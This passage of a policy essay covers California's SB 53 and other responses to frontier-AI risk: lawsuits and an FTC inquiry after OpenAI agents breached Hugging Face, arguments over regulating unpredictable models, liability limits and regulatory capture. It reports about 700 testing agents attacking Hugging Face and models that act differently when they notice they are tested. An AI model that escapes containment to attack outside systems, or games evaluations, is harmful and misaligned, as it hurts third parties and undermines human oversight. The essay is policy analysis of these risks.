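As a middle course, a legislature could require every framework to state certain things precisely, such as the company's risk tolerance and the evidence it will need before a release. Companies would still choose their own methods, but they could no longer protect themselves by being vague.

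### Complaints, lawsuits and the FTC inquiry

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how much a company gains from unclear wording. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the accusation was especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

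At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A lawyer could dispute that, but the office that receives the reports has interpreted the law narrowly. In the office's view, the developer had no duty to report the breach, even though it is the most serious known failure of control at an American AI developer.

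When California sued OpenAI over the breach in November, it relied on its much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not require a death or injury. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while telling the public that its testing was strictly controlled, so a voluntary promise can have legal consequences even without a law like SB 53. But the fines are lower. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each of OpenAI's foundation and its company. The state would have to prove 200 violations against both defendants to match the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

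Other plaintiffs also rely on general law. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Florida's suit has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability for a defective design, according to PPC Land. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, seeking a court order under California's unfair competition law.

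The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI since the summer. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

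Even without an AI law, the FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead consumers on something that matters to them. It can also act against a practice that causes consumers substantial injury, if they could not reasonably have avoided the injury and the benefits do not outweigh it. Advertising strict testing and not carrying it out might count as deception, but honestly describing poor testing would not. The injury rule might not cover a stranger whose server an AI agent attacks, because the stranger may not count as a consumer.

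The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It first obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Such an order could make a developer's promises binding, as SB 53 does, but only for that developer and only after something had gone wrong.

### The case against regulating what nobody understands

Both sides of the debate cite the fact that developers can't fully predict what a new model will do. Opponents of regulation usually add that the models are too complex for outsiders, that developers know the most and move the fastest, and that early rules would lock in bad methods.

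AI models are hard to understand, a point President Trump relied on when he signed the September accord, but their developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic's researchers cannot identify a dangerous ability by reading a model's parameters. When outsiders have had good access, they have found important things that the developer missed or understated, as METR did with the pace of research at Anthropic. In many cases outsiders are limited more by a lack of access than by a lack of intelligence, and a law can give them access.

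Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, separates two reasons why people may be unable to evaluate an AI system: its developer may withhold information, or the system may be hard to evaluate even with full access. Outsiders could easily assess COMPAS, a program American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, if the company did not keep its method secret. Disclosure would solve most of that problem. A frontier model, however, may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, and even complete access to its parameters and training records would not reveal everything. Rost's ratings are one analyst's judgement of six cases, but the distinction holds up without them. It weakens the case for relying on disclosure alone, but it gives no reason to trust the developer instead, because the model may also behave differently in the developer's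 own tests.

The claim that developers know the most is largely true, since they have the logs, the computing power and most of the specialists. They can also change a safeguard in an afternoon, whereas California took 15 months from the veto of its first bill to SB 53 taking effect.

However, developers can know more about their systems than anyone else and still not know enough. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out about the Medicare breach. If a developer has nearly all the information, that is also a reason to require it to share some. Tax authorities, for example, require companies to report their income because companies know it better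 than officials do.

The worry that regulation would lock in bad methods is much stronger. Suppose a 2023 law had defined a dangerous model as one that passed a certain biology quiz. Anthropic can no longer learn much about the risk from such quizzes, because its models pass most of them. The law would have forced every developer to keep running an uninformative test, or would have banned models that might be harmless. Wildeford illustrates the harm with driverless cars. They are arguably already safer than human drivers, but regulators hold them to such a high standard that few people can use them.

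SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations may become outdated because it doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer a question. According to the law's preamble, smaller models may need legislation later. The California Legislature's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that a state department will advise on updating the law's scope.

This objection applies to rules about method. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, accepts it in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* but still defends SB 53, arguing that disclosure and incident reports leave companies free to experiment.

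### The case for regulating because nobody understands

Supporters of regulation also point to companies' ignorance of their own systems. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by Public Citizen and its allies, argues that companies cannot protect the public from systems they do not understand.

A developer's statement that its model is safe is weak evidence if the developer cannot predict how the model will behave with new tools or alongside other agents. The companies sometimes acknowledge this problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's view that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

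But weak evidence that an AI system is safe doesn't show that it is dangerous, and an official's assurance would have most of the same problems as a developer's. To justify regulation, supporters also need to show that developers have too little incentive to take enough care on their own.

Regulation can take into account the people harmed by a developer's mistakes. A developer receives most of the profit from taking a risk but bears only part of the loss, so it will accept more risk than the other people exposed to that risk would. Hugging Face and the Australian government, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents. Wheeler makes a related argument for bringing developers' decisions into line with the public interest in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings, 2026).

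A rule that makes companies pay for harm would correct this for ordinary accidents. It works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a disaster would cost *H*, has a probability of *p*, and the company is worth *W*, the company's expected payment is

*p* × min(*H*, *W*).

Suppose a company worth $200 billion could earn $5 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $2 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. It therefore gains from the release even if the law makes it fully liable. Insurance would help only if insurers could sell enough coverage. The same complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

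The benefits also reach other people. A model that speeds up the search for a cancer drug may be worth far more to patients than the developer can charge. A developer that considered only its own profits could therefore be too cautious about a useful product as well as too bold about a dangerous one. The argument about harms is strongest where the possible harm is very large and falls on non-customers.

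Wildeford adds that society usually learns to regulate from disasters. In 1911 a dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people and led the state to pass its first dam safety law. Learning this way is terrible but tolerable when each disaster is local, and it fails if the first serious accident is too large to recover from.

### Unpredictable and foreseeable

In its complaint against OpenAI, California states that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both statements can be true, though OpenAI's lawyers may call them contradictory. If a zookeeper leaves a tiger's cage open, anyone could foresee that the tiger might escape and hurt somebody, even without knowing which street it will take. Similarly, OpenAI's staff could have foreseen that agents built to hack, running without their usual safeguards in a poorly contained environment,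 might hack something, even though nobody there could have predicted that about 700 agents would attack Hugging Face in particular.

In many places, the law has long required the owner of a wild animal to pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. The victim does not have to explain the animal's behaviour or show which precaution was missing. Under a similar rule for AI agents, courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field without settled methods. But the rule would discourage some useful products, and courts would still have to decide whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay.

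Different rules require a regulator to know very different things.

| Rule | What the authority has to know | Does unpredictability count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must use particular tests or safeguards | Which methods work, now and in a few years | Yes, strongly |
| No release without approval | How much evidence is enough, and how much delay costs | Partly |
| Developers must publish their assessments | What the developer did and found | No, though the findings may mislead |
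| Developers must admit inspectors | Where to look | No |
| Developers must report incidents | What happened | No, it makes the reports more useful |
| Developers must pay for harm | Who caused the harm and what it cost | No, but payment comes too late for a catastrophe |

Incident reports are more valuable if nobody can predict failures, because they help people learn quickly from the ones that occur. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need, because legislators who act early may entrench bad policies and those who wait may leave the public exposed (Ziosi, 2026).

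Approval before release is the hardest case. Nobody has a method for proving that a frontier model is safe, so a law requiring such proof would amount to a ban, which some people want. By early 2025, according to Rost, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI. This may reflect sensible caution or lost benefits to patients, and the number alone does not show which. A more workable rule would require approval only above a certain level of danger and accept a reasoned argument for safety instead of proof. Legislators have to set that level by deciding how much risk the public should bear for how much benefit, and a developer's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on that question.

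### What regulators lack

Even a well-designed law needs experts to administer it, but few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge a developer's safety argument, and developers can pay them far more than a state government can. California's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, reviews the state's AI incident reports and must now judge whether an AI agent deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

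An inspector with full legal powers could establish many simple facts, such as whether anyone read the alerts on June 27. But the inspector would face the same measurement problems as everyone else, and more staff would not give regulators valid tests.

Regulation also cannot reach every developer or every copy of a model. The EU can fine a foreign company that does business in Europe, but it has limited power over one with no sales or assets there. SB 53's main duties do not apply to a developer with revenue below $500 million, even if its model is as capable as a larger rival's. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, a regulator can order the developer to stop distributing it but cannot recall copies already downloaded, so any check on such models has to come before release.

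Courts may narrow the laws too. In December 2025 xAI challenged a different California law, which makes companies disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law an unconstitutional "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 is less exposed to this objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets, though redactions leave readers with less to check. Developers must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

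Finally, nobody has shown that the new laws reduce harm. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The breach does not prove the law useless, since the law was not designed to prevent such a breach and may have prevented others. To measure its effect, researchers would want to compare similar developers just above and just below the $500 million threshold, but there are too few frontier developers for the comparison to mean much. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. If companies report only the few events that meet the legal definition, the summaries will be nearly empty, and readers will be unable to tell whether there were few incidents or the definition left most of them out.

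The evidence for voluntary measures is no better than the evidence for binding rules. Such rules have helped in other industries, so they would probably help with AI too, though this is less certain because the hazards of AI are harder to measure.

### Capture by large developers

Regulation can also fail because the companies shape it, which economists call capture. SB 53 shows signs of this. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed.

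| Subject | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None; the developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Reportable incidents | Broader | Mostly limited to those that cause actual harm |
| False statements | No exception for good faith | Exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |

The official analyses of the bill record these changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in July 2025 that audits would start in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Winshell's later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), describes late amendments that reduced the number of employees the law protects. Some of the changes have good reasons. An exception for good faith, for example, makes companies less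 afraid to publish an honest judgement that may turn out to be wrong. But all the changes in the table made the law easier on developers.

Large companies can also gain from strict rules if smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them, and some now ask for legislation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments would need to define the safe frontier in law in 2027. Such requests may be sincere, and SB 53's revenue threshold protects small developers from most of its costs. Companies also care about which government writes the rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating other governments' requirements and said it intended to sign the EU's Code. Avoiding duplication saves everyone money, but it can also let a company choose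 the regulator it prefers.

People also move between the two sides. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected their conclusions. There are so few experts that a rule against such moves would leave regulators with even fewer people who understand the subject, so disclosure like the Carnegie report's is probably the best available safeguard.

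The risk of regulatory capture is a weak reason to prefer voluntary measures. A developer that writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the framework already has what a company could hope to gain by capturing a regulator. Capture does more damage when a weak law displaces something stronger. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's legislators opened their new session in December with bills on self-improving AI and independent oversight of developers. The public might gain if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one that had strong audits and real penalties, but developers would be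 freer than they were before California acted if Congress overrode those laws and accepted the companies' own promises.
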